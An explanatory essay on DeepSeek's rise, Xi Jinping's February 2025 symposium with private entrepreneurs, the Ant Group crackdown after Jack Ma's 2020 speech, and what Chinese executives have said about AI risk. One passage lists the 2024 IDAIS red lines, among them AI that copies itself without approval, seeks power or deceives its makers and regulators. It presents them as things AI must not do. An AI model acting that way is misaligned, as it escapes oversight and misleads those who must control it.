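# DeepSeek, Xi Jinping's February 2025 symposium with private entrepreneurs, and what Chinese executives say about AI risk

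## What could a Chinese technology executive safely say before 2025?

DeepSeek is a private Chinese company that builds large AI models. Its R1 model startled the industry in January 2025, and on 17 February its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium in Beijing to which Xi Jinping, the head of the Chinese Communist Party, had invited private entrepreneurs. Jack Ma, co-founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, also attended, which many observers took as a sign that several bad years for private technology firms were over. It is harder to tell whether the symposium also changed what executives felt free to say about the dangers of AI. That depends on what they could say before, and any account of that has to start with a speech about banking that Ma gave in 2020.

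An executive's latitude is how far he or she can go in public without expecting a penalty from the state. China has no published rule on what a company founder may say about a regulator or a policy, so people infer their latitude from political signals. These are acts or texts by the leadership from which officials and firms work out what it now favours, tolerates or punishes. A signal can be a phrase from a meeting of the Politburo (the Party's top leadership body), a guest list or an arrest. Self-censorship is holding back words for fear of a penalty, without being ordered to, and it is hard to detect from outside. For example, a founder who never mentions catastrophic risk (the risk that AI causes mass harm, through misuse or through systems that escape human control) may fear a penalty or may simply not believe in the risk.

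The way Chinese regulators work helps explain why signals carry so much weight. In *Agility Over Stability*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2022) describes top leaders who have great power but little specialist knowledge, and who therefore delegate to regulators. While the leadership is promoting innovation, regulators avoid enforcement that might slow growth. Problems build up, and the leaders are slow to hear of them. When a crisis breaks, the leaders step in and agencies at every level turn aggressive at once, with few courts to restrain them. Firms adapt by lobbying in private and by fitting their business plans to the leadership's agenda, which Zhang calls an important means of self-protection. Her model concerns business regulation, not speech. But if enforcement can swing from lax to harsh in a few months, the fact that a remark went unpunished last year is weak evidence that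 it is safe now.

### The Bund speech and the Ant share sale

Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, ran the payment app Alipay and arranged consumer loans that banks mostly funded. On 25 August 2020, it filed to list shares in Hong Kong and was also expected to list in Shanghai, according to TechNode's *Ant Group* (2020). The share sale, at about $37 billion, would have been the largest initial public offering in history. On 24 October, days before trading was due to begin, Ma addressed bankers and regulators at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai.

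Interconnected's English translation, *Jack Ma Bund Finance Summit speech*, shows that the full speech was more careful than its reputation suggests. Ma began with the Basel Accords, the international standards for controlling risk in banks. He likened them to a seniors' club because they treat the ailments of old, overcomplicated financial systems, whereas China's problem was that it hardly had a system. He said regulators were good at intervening but bad at watching how an industry develops, and that they kept their own departments free of risk while leaving the whole economy exposed. He also said Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral. He wanted to replace this with credit based on big data, which was Ant's business.

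Ma also took precautions, but they did not protect him. He called himself a retired non-professional, admitted that he had been torn about speaking, and cited Xi twice with approval. He interpreted Xi's phrase about improving the capacity to govern as meaning orderly regulation that still allows development. So he attacked the regulators while presenting his views as consistent with Xi's.

Reuters reconstructed the next ten days from anonymous interviews with about a dozen officials, executives and investors. *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth* (Zhai, Zhu and Leng, 2020) reports that people close to Ma had seen the tone of the speech beforehand and urged him to soften it, but he refused. Senior financial officials were furious. Regulators began compiling reports on Ant, including one on how its credit products encouraged poor and young people to build up debt. The general office of the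 State Council, China's cabinet, gathered public reactions to the speech and sent them to Xi and other leaders, who asked for a thorough investigation.

On 2 November four regulatory bodies summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. The same day regulators published draft rules under which an online lender would have to fund at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank. Ant had about 2% of its loans on its own books. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November, two days before the shares were to start trading, and Ant froze the Hong Kong listing. The Wall Street Journal then reported, again citing unnamed officials, that Xi had personally made the decision. Reuters (2020) relayed the report and could not get comment from Ant or the government.

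Ma dropped out of sight for several months, according to HKU Bulletin's *China's Jumpy Take on Tech* (2022). A year after the failed listing, he made a low-key trip to Europe, which Dawn's *Jack Ma, Trump and Xi* (2021) treated as his first tentative step back onto the world stage. His speech in support of AI in December 2024 was still unusual enough that Chen (2024) called it "rare" in the headline, *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown*.

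The campaign against large private technology firms, usually known as the crackdown, soon reached well beyond Ant. Official policy turned to curbing the "disorderly expansion of capital", a phrase quoted in the law firm Loeb & Loeb's commentary *Xi's Messages From Private Enterprise Symposium*. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power, and in October it fined the food-delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan (roughly $530 million). In July 2021 the internet regulator opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after Didi listed in New York, and a year later fined it about $1.2 billion. Regulators fined Ant a little under $1 billion in July 2023, which many investors took to mark the end of the crackdown.

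### What the speech did and did not cause

Chandler and McGregor (2020), in *Jack Ma's stalled IPO is about more than Beijing saving face*, found it too simple to say, as most early commentary did, that Jack Ma insulted the regulators and they punished him. They took up the argument of Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, that the halt was part of a broad campaign against platform companies, planned for many months and with considerable public support. Draft antimonopoly rules for internet platforms came out a week after the suspension, and officials usually take more than a fortnight to write such rules. Rui Ma even wondered whether the coming rules had partly prompted the speech, since Ant's executives were too well connected not to know about them, and the speech may have been a last attempt to turn opinion against them.

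The Reuters interviews partly support this. The central bank had tried to regulate Ant's payment and wealth-management business about five years earlier, but dropped the plan after Ma lobbied the central government directly. Ant denied that he had bypassed the usual process. Two people told Reuters that leading companies, including Ant, knew the details of the lending rules weeks before they were published. Ant denied this too, although a rival lender, Lufax, had already described similar requirements to its investors.

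There was also a reasonable case against Ma on the merits, which the Chinese press made before the listing was stopped. Two days after the speech, Hu Yue argued in Caixin's *Jack Ma Needs a Refresher on How Financial Regulation Works* (2020) that Ant had profited for years from escaping the capital requirements that apply to ordinary lenders. If a lender keeps the gains from innovation while society bears the losses, regulators have reason to act regardless of what the lender's founder says in public.

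Still, a planned tightening doesn't explain the timing. If the authorities had already decided to stop the sale, it is hard to see why they let Ant price its shares and let small investors rush to order them. Half of Reuters' interviewees called the speech the trigger for a major escalation. In February 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported a further explanation, that an official investigation before the listing had found politically connected investors who stood to profit. Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO* notes that one early backer, the buyout firm Boyu Capital, had a grandson of the former president Jiang Zemin as a partner. The inside accounts rely on anonymous sources, some of them officials with an interest in how the story was told, so nobody outside the leadership can say with much confidence how much each cause mattered.

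In Project Syndicate's *China's Regulatory War on Ant*, Zhang argues that the speech looked like a random event but that bureaucratic politics made Ant's debacle inevitable. That seems roughly right for the new rules, but less so for the halt at two days' notice. The speech probably determined the timing and severity of the crackdown.

For other executives the distinction may not have mattered much, because they could not know what would have happened if Ma had kept quiet. They saw a famous founder criticise regulators and lose a record share sale ten days later. Until then he had been unusually safe. In 2014 he had joked that one should love the government but not marry it. *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech* (Elegant and Chandler, 2020) describes him as moving between two roles, upstart disrupter and national champion (someone whose company the state and the public treat as carrying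 the country's technological hopes). Reuters' sources thought that national pride in his success was one reason regulators had left him alone for so long, but that protection could evidently lapse.

### Others who paid for their words

Ma lost money, influence and his public role, but he was not imprisoned. Critics of the Party's leader have been punished far more severely. In early 2020, Ren Zhiqiang, a retired property developer and Party member, circulated an essay on the handling of the coronavirus outbreak. Without naming Xi, he described a naked clown who insisted on being emperor. In September 2020, a month before the Bund Summit, a Beijing court sentenced him to 18 years in prison on formal charges of corruption and bribery.

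Sun Dawu's case is harder to classify. Sun built a large farming business in Hebei province, praised human rights lawyers, and in 2019 publicly contradicted local officials about the spread of swine fever among his pigs. Police detained him in November 2020 after a land dispute between his company and a state-owned farm. In July 2021 a court sentenced him to 18 years as well, on charges that included illegal fundraising and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", an offence that Chinese prosecutors often use against critics. The verdict doesn't show whether his politics or the land dispute mattered more.

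Wang Xing, the founder of Meituan, was hurt mainly by investors. In May 2021 he posted a ninth-century poem about the emperor who burned books, and readers took it as a jab at the government. Wang deleted the post and explained that he had been thinking of competitors, but Meituan's shares still fell steeply. The poem cannot have started the antitrust investigation that ended in Meituan's fine, because that had opened the month before. The episode does show how nervous everyone had become, since shareholders were pricing in a punishment for the poem before any official had commented on it.

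The penalties were thus harsher when the target was more senior. Ren went to prison after mocking the leader, while Ma lost a share sale after criticising regulators. None of these men got into trouble for his opinions about technology itself. Ma's speech came closest, since he was defending a way of using data, but officials were angry that he had attacked their competence in front of their peers.

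### Xi's reassurance of November 2018

Two years earlier, on 1 November 2018, Xi had tried to reassure private entrepreneurs at a symposium in the Great Hall of the People. Robin Li of the search company Baidu and Pony Ma of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, attended, according to CCAS's *Xi Jinping Reassures Private Enterprises*. The economy was slowing, and Xi told one guest that he had come to boost their confidence. China Daily quoted him as saying that private entrepreneurs "belong to our own family" and should feel "totally reassured". *Aid to private businesses pledged* (An, 2018) reports that Xi insisted the Party's policy of encouraging private business had not changed. Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, told China Daily that the speech had inspired him.

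Xi attached six measures. In the official English extract, *Boost the Private Sector* (2021), they cover lower taxes, easier borrowing, fair competition, better execution of policy, cleaner relations between officials and business, and the safety of entrepreneurs and their property. Under the last of these, he told investigators to take a long view of firms' past irregularities and, when in doubt, to favour the accused. He also told officials to listen to entrepreneurs' "opinions and appeals". That is the nearest the extract comes to a promise about speech, and it concerns complaints to officials, not public criticism of them. Xi also asked entrepreneurs to love the Party, obey the law and concentrate on their main business. The measures for fair competition include a call for stronger enforcement against monopolies, the ground on which the market regulator later fined Alibaba.

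Regulators summoned Ma two years and one day after that symposium. The text left room, at least on paper, for nearly everything that followed, so it would be too simple to say that Xi had broken his word. But the leadership's worries had changed since 2018, when they were slow growth and falling confidence. By 2020, a senior regulatory source told Reuters, one of the government's main aims was to keep the pandemic from setting off a financial crisis, and Ma had misjudged the shift.

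One case is not enough to establish how long such a reassurance lasts, but this one suggests that it lasts about as long as the problem that prompted it remains the top priority. Loeb & Loeb notes that Xi did not hold another such symposium until February 2025. Anyone who remembered the first had reason to give less weight to the second.

### What company leaders had already said about AI

It would be natural to expect that after the crackdown no Chinese executive would go near a subject as alarming as catastrophic risk from AI. Several did. On 10 and 11 March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private conferences. Their joint text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), opens with "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The signers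 proposed five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without human approval
- seek undue power
- help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- deceive its makers or regulators about any of these abilities

They also wanted governments to register the largest training runs, and wanted developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

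Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, a leading Chinese maker of large models, signed this statement. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as a signatory, along with Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security company RealAI. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, noted that neither Zhang Peng nor Li had voiced major concern about such risks before, and that the statement did not bind their companies. Zhang Hongjiang, a former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft who by then had chaired a Beijing research institute, went further in his own remarks that month. He called for at least 10 or 15% of AI research spending to go to safety because AI might lead to human extinction.

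Zhipu signed again in May, this time as a company. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) sets out the promises that Zhipu and 15 other companies made at the AI summit in Seoul. Each would publish a framework for measuring the dangers of its most advanced models, define which risks were intolerable, and in the extreme case "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Zhang Peng supplied a statement on the duty to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, with human values. In September Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed another scientists' statement in Venice.

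Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese firms, and doubts that they stayed out for lack of interest. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges drawn up under an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The pledges include research into "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (China AI Industry Alliance, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*).

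Nothing suggests that Zhang Peng or his company suffered for any of this. That is less surprising given that the signers in Beijing had asked officials to supervise their industry more closely, whereas Ma had told officials that they worried too much about risk. The organisers said that senior officials at the Beijing meeting welcomed the result. According to AI Safety in China, Premier Li Qiang had called human control over AI a red line at Davos that January, so an executive who warned of catastrophe in those terms was following a political signal.

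But executives revealed little by signing. Other people drafted the words, many signatories shared the risk, and apart from Zhang Peng's few sentences for Seoul, the companies added little about what they feared from their own models. The pledges that most Chinese firms accepted were also the milder ones. Singer points out that the Seoul text centres on red lines and on what a company will do if its model reaches them, while the Chinese text gives more room to data security and open-source software. He suggests that firm red lines might have looked too restrictive to a government anxious, after the crackdown, to show that it was embracing AI.

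## How did DeepSeek become a national champion within weeks?

DeepSeek was still little known to the public when it signed the AI Safety Commitments. Liang Wenfeng had founded it in 2023 in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded in 2015 that uses mathematical models to trade. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an interview from early 2025, the technology investor Kevin Xu describes the company as closer to a university laboratory than a start-up. It had about 150 engineers, many of them recent graduates, and no public relations department. High-Flyer had probably run its own data centre since 2019, so researchers could test ideas without waiting weeks for chips.

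Liang had looked for venture capital and found none, because Chinese funds did not want to back research without a product. This turned out to suit him, because with High-Flyer paying, nobody outside could set DeepSeek a revenue target, and it could work on AGI. According to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits*, he told the news outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. He also chose to release open weights, the models' trained parameters, so that anyone could run or alter them. In *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile that the broker Fidelity republished, he calls open source "a cultural practice, rather than a business practice".

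DeepSeek's story had a patriotic side before any official took it up. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, saw a shift between the two long interviews Liang had given by then. In the first, from 2023, Liang talked mostly about benefits to humanity. In the second, he was keener to show that Chinese engineers could do original research and didn't have to rely on commercialising Western inventions.

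### What the two models did

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). It is a "mixture of experts" model, in which a routing step picks the few parts of the network that suit each token. This makes V3 much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests.

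R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek built it on V3 and trained it to work through a problem before answering. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, which starts with R1-Zero, an experimental version that learns without being shown how to reason. The model writes 16 answers to each question. A program checks each answer and assigns it a reward, comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running computer code against test cases. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

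During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. Its answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read, so for R1 the researchers added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and further training on ordinary tasks such as writing. DeepSeek published the method and the weights, whereas OpenAI had released a reasoning model the previous September without publishing its method. By September 2025 users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

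### What the famous training cost leaves out

The most widely repeated figure was $5.6 million, V3's supposed cost. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. On the 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips it used, that is about eight weeks of computing. The figure covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research, failed experiments or salaries. Because it is based on an assumed rent, it also doesn't show the price of the data centre. heise online's *DeepSeek*, drawing on the research firm SemiAnalysis, concludes that the figure is probably a small part of the total cost.

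DeepSeek disclosed this in its technical report, which states that the sum excludes prior research and experiments. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* first criticised the number, then added a note that the problem was mostly how the public had interpreted it. People were comparing the cost of one final training run with broader figures, such as the one given in 2023 by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that training his company's foundational models cost "much more" than $100 million.

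R1's own cost became public only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story, reports that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $82,000, so the $294,000 must include other work, presumably the run that produced R1-Zero. It does not include the cost of V3.

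Which chips DeepSeek used is also disputed. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China after Washington banned sales of its stronger A100 and H100 there in 2022. DeepSeek admitted in the Nature supplement that it also owned A100s and had used them for preparatory work. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had acquired large volumes of H100s despite the ban, and Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Even on the least flattering account, a small Chinese laboratory had come close to the best American models with fewer resources than most people had thought necessary.

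About a week later, on Monday 27 January, investors sold technology shares around the world, fearing that cheaper models would reduce demand for expensive chips. Nvidia fell by about 17% and lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss of any American company.

### From the premier's table to the district office

China's leadership noticed DeepSeek before Wall Street did. On 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the crash, Liang attended a symposium in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang was collecting experts' opinions on government policy. The state broadcaster CCTV showed Liang among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates. Officials must have chosen the guests before R1 was out, when Liang was still almost unknown to the public. They probably invited him because of V3 and the reputation DeepSeek already had within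 the industry.

The crash brought DeepSeek fame and gave it national significance. Feng Ji, the creator of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, had already said DeepSeek could shape China's destiny, and after 27 January many people found this plausible. American export controls were supposed to hold Chinese AI back, but DeepSeek had apparently got round them through ingenuity. It also helped that its founder and nearly all of its researchers had studied at Chinese universities.

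Government bodies and state-owned companies adopted DeepSeek's models within days. In the first week of February, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publicised that all three state-owned telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, now offered the models. State oil companies installed them on their own systems. By the middle of the month, Shenzhen's Futian district was using 70 "AI civil servants" based on DeepSeek to handle paperwork.

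Open weights made this speed possible. A district office could install the model without a contract or permission from DeepSeek and keep its documents on its own servers. For a local official, installing it was a cheap and visible way to act on a political signal. I don't take every installation as proof that the software was useful, and hardly any earned DeepSeek money.

The premier's invitation, the markets and the rush of installations had largely made DeepSeek a national champion before Xi received Liang and other entrepreneurs on 17 February, and that meeting confirmed its status. Liang contributed little to this in public. The Star notes that CCTV showed him only briefly at the symposium and that the state media's account did not quote him. In the month after R1's release, he gave no interviews, and his company turned away visitors and would-be investors.

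### Passports, American trips and investors

The new status also brought restrictions, though the evidence for them is thinner than the many retellings suggest. The main source is an article by Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu, The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, from March 2025. It contains two claims, and each has its own sources:

- Three unnamed people familiar with the company told the reporters that its executives had forbidden some staff who worked on AI models to travel abroad freely.
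- Two other unnamed people told them that the Zhejiang government had begun to screen potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person.

The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds, again citing insiders, that employees had to surrender their passports, but says it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the rule. A company with valuable secrets might well do this on its own. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs against traveling to the United States, for fear of what might happen to their research. Later accounts often merge this warning with the passport story, but it amounted to advice for the whole industry.

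In 2026, Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at DeepSeek and Alibaba needed official approval before leaving the country, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Bloomberg's sources were also anonymous, and did not specify how widely the rule applied or to which jobs. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers collected the passports, saying staff might have access to state or commercial secrets. Some employers called this company policy and others called it government guidance, and in practice the two were hard to tell apart.

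All of these claims rest on unnamed sources. Still, three newsrooms described similar restrictions over more than a year, which is decent evidence that some such restrictions exist, and Bloomberg's later report makes it more likely that the state was behind them. The number of DeepSeek employees affected is unknown. The claim that investors were screened has the weakest support, since it comes from two people in one article. The screening may also have made little difference in 2025. A person close to the company told the South China Morning Post that February, in the story The Star carried, that DeepSeek was in no hurry to raise money.

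### New models and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026, 484 days after V3. It drew less attention than R1, and most of that attention went to its low price and to the company's cooperation with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Digital Today, a Korean outlet summarising the South China Morning Post, reports that the research and engineering staff had grown to 270, and that only two of the 18 main contributors to R1 had left. Liang had rarely appeared in public since the symposium, and a senior researcher, Chen Deli, increasingly spoke for the company in his place.

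DeepSeek's work with Huawei has since gone much further. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, explain it as a trade. Huawei has chips but no leading laboratory to prove they can train and run the best models, while DeepSeek has the models but can't buy the computing power it needs. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released versions of its basic software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. On 1 December it published the code it uses to run a newer model, V4.1 Flash, for its users on those chips, and said the chips were already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

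That code is for running a finished model. Training a new one is harder, and the release doesn't show that DeepSeek can do it without Nvidia. Shan and Patel nevertheless expect the company to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027, partly because it faces internal and external pressure to build a fully Chinese system. Chu (2026) reported with evident satisfaction in the state-run Global Times article *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that shares in companies linked to Huawei's chips jumped the day after the December release. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 had relied on Nvidia hardware, but the company was now helping to replace it, which is much closer to what Beijing wants from a national champion.

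### Who owns DeepSeek now

Xu guessed in early 2025 that DeepSeek could keep living off the hedge fund for at least another year or two. About sixteen months later, in June 2026, the company closed its first outside funding round. After a pause, it closed a second in October. The figures below come from two Chinese reports, except for the first valuation, which comes from Jiang (2026), *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The Chinese reports are Guo (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, and a summary by the technology outlet Zhidongxi of details that The Information obtained for *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* (2026).

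| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | about 51 billion yuan (over $7 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Value of the company afterwards | about 400 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
| From Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| From the battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |

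Liang took care to keep control. Before the first round he had raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%, enough to block any major decision, since Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for those. He then put in about 20 billion yuan, which made him the largest investor in his own company. The other investors put their money into a partnership that he managed, and got no votes. The one exception was the national AI fund, which contributed just under 1 billion yuan and apparently kept its voting rights. According to Jiang's sources, Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

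The second round separated funding from voting rights in the same way, but the investors had changed. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports, based on company records, that China Mobile and an entity under the brokerage CITIC Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the money. The state-owned chip maker SMIC and the insurer China Life also invested, as did Boyu Capital, the early backer of Ant. According to The Information, DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target midway because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising and the company wanted a reserve in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble.

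I doubt that the missing votes matter much to the state, since officials did not need shares in Ant to stop its listing. The voting arrangement does protect Liang from commercial shareholders who might want products and profits sooner than he does, which had worried him since he first sought capital. His next step, a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, where Ant had also planned to list, would expose him more to regulators. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities, now also a shareholder, to prepare the listing, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026), which cites Reuters.

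## What happened at Xi's symposium, and what did it signal?

No transcript of Xi's morning symposium with the entrepreneurs has appeared. The state news agency Xinhua published a summary the same day, state television showed some footage, and six months later a Party journal printed the main part of Xi's speech. Executives who did not attend had to infer from this material what the leadership now expected of them.

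### Who was in the room

Wang Huning presided over the symposium, and Xi listened to the guests before giving a speech, according to the official account, Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). Two early press accounts, Bloomberg's *Xi hosts summit with Jack Ma, Chinese private sector leaders* (2025) and Caixin's *Six Messages on the Private Sector From Xi’s Meeting With Business Leaders* (2025), wrongly had Xi running the meeting. Wang chairs the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body through which the Party keeps in touch with groups outside it, including private business. Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang also attended the morning meeting, so four of the seven members of the Politburo's Standing Committee were there.

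Xinhua's Chinese-language readout (the official summary) names five more senior officials, including Li Shulei, who heads the Party's propaganda department. The readout does not explain why he attended, and it would be rash to infer a message about speech from his presence.

Six entrepreneurs spoke:

- Ren Zhengfei of Huawei
- Wang Chuanfu of the electric car maker BYD
- Liu Yonghao of the farming group New Hope
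- Yu Renrong of the chip designer Will Semiconductor
- Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree
- Lei Jun of Xiaomi

Bloomberg's early story gave the impression that Jack Ma had also spoken, but the official list of speakers includes neither him nor Liang Wenfeng. They were the two guests who mattered most to outside observers, and apparently they only listened.

*Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma* (Gordon, 2025) describes how Chinese commentators studied the photos and video of the symposium and drew up seating charts. Ren and Wang Chuanfu sat directly in front of Xi, the Australian newspaper Shepparton News reported. Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* used the footage to identify others in the front row, including Jack Ma, Liang, Pony Ma of Tencent, Zeng Yuqun of the battery maker CATL, and the heads of a dairy company and a cybersecurity firm. Jack Ma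 also shook Xi's hand. The China analyst Bill Bishop, quoted in University of Technology Sydney's *What does Jack Ma's return to the spotlight mean?*, called the seat and the handshake "clear signs he has been rehabilitated", even though Ma did not speak.

Investors paid as much attention to who was missing. Robin Li of Baidu had attended Xi's symposium in 2018, but nobody could find him in the pictures this time. Baidu's shares fell by more than 8% in Hong Kong and the company lost $2.4 billion in value, according to DealStreetAsia's *Baidu shares slide amid speculation after founder misses meeting with Xi*. Two people familiar with the matter said that ByteDance's founder was also absent. Silicon UK's *China President Xi Meets With Top Tech Leaders* lists another absentee, Richard Liu of the online retailer JD.com, whose shares fell by more than 3%. The companies gave no explanation at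 the time, and the reasons may have been mundane. As with Wang Xing's poem in 2021, shareholders guessed that officials were displeased and sold before any official had said so. Wang was at the symposium, which suggests that the poem had done him no lasting harm.

The Japanese research institute RIETI counted 31 invited entrepreneurs, many of them founders of companies in semiconductors, AI, new energy and robotics. Five were born after 1980. None came from property development, which had been one of the main sources of private fortunes in China until the housing market collapsed. Six of the companies were based in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province. Baidu and ByteDance, both large AI developers, were not represented, so Xi was evidently not trying to gather the leaders of Chinese AI.

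### What Xi promised and what he asked for

*Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published the fullest text of the speech on 15 August 2025. Pekingnology's *Xi's speech to private entrepreneurs in Feb 2025 now available* (2025) translates it. Xi began by saying that the Party's basic policies on private business "cannot be changed, and they will not be changed". He said private firms make up more than 92% of all Chinese enterprises and provide over 80% of urban jobs and more than half of tax revenue, which helps explain why he offered that assurance.

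Xi's practical promises addressed long-standing complaints from Chinese businesspeople. He wanted a new, clearer list of the sectors closed to private investors, with all other sectors open to them. He also wanted private firms to be able to compete for infrastructure work, borrow more cheaply and lead major national research projects. State-owned companies and government bodies owed private suppliers a lot of money, and Xi told them to repay it faster, partly with newly issued local government bonds. He told officials to stop imposing arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and seizures, and singled out authorities who pursue companies in other regions for profit.

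Xi carefully hedged his promise on enforcement. He explained that "lawful rights and interests" covers only lawful interests, and that protection "in accordance with law" means nobody gets favours outside the law. Illegal conduct by any type of company would still lead to investigation. In 2018 he had told investigators to favour the accused in doubtful cases from the past, but the 2025 text contains nothing as generous. A founder who remembered what happened to Ant would have noticed that every measure of the crackdown had a legal basis or acquired one soon afterwards.

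In return, Xi asked entrepreneurs to love their country and be grateful for the Party's policies. He wanted them to stick to their core business, build up their own technology, improve their management and train successors. They should also obey the law, hold "correct values", treat workers well and step forward when the country is in crisis. In Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years*, Liu Xingguo, a researcher at the China Enterprise Confederation, described these demands as one of the meeting's three key messages, alongside the support for private business and the hopes for new industries.

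### Did he mention AI or public speech?

Neither the Chinese readout nor the *Qiushi* text mentions artificial intelligence. Xi said a technological revolution was hitting traditional companies hard. He asked firms to improve their "risk-prevention mechanisms", but in a passage about shareholders and internal supervision, where the risks are clearly commercial.

We can infer almost nothing about Xi's view of catastrophic AI risk from its absence in the speech. The speech was about private ownership in general, and it did not discuss chips or electric cars either, although makers of both sat in front of him. Still, an executive who wanted to warn about AI could not cite the speech as political cover.

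Xi made no promise about public speech either. Three passages come close to the subject, and they don't help an outspoken executive much:

- He listed "discordant voices in society regarding the private economy" among the sector's difficulties. He meant people who attack private business, not businesspeople who attack policy.
- He asked entrepreneurs to deal with officials candidly. The same sentence forbids them to bribe or entrap those officials, so he was talking about honest dealings behind closed doors.
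- He told private firms to align their thinking and actions with the leadership's assessment of the situation at home and abroad. If anything, this narrows what a company head can say.

*Qiushi* described its version as the main part of the speech, so Xi may have addressed these matters in remarks it left out. But any such remarks could reassure only the people who heard them.

Xi said he had called the meeting to hear from entrepreneurs directly, and six of them gave their opinions. Official media printed none of their suggestions, according to a report on the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity (2025). Readers can only guess at them from Xi's reply, which addressed the problems that private firms raised most often. Ma had got into trouble in 2020 for criticising regulators in public. The 2025 meeting showed that the leadership was willing to listen to company founders, as long as the public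 heard only Xi's side.

### Whose reputation the state protected afterwards

Around the time of the symposium, the Supreme People's Court published six "typical cases", decisions it presents as examples for lower courts. According to Geopolitechs, all six concerned the reputations of companies, in fields from traditional industry to technology and credit, and responded to earlier smears against private firms and their owners.

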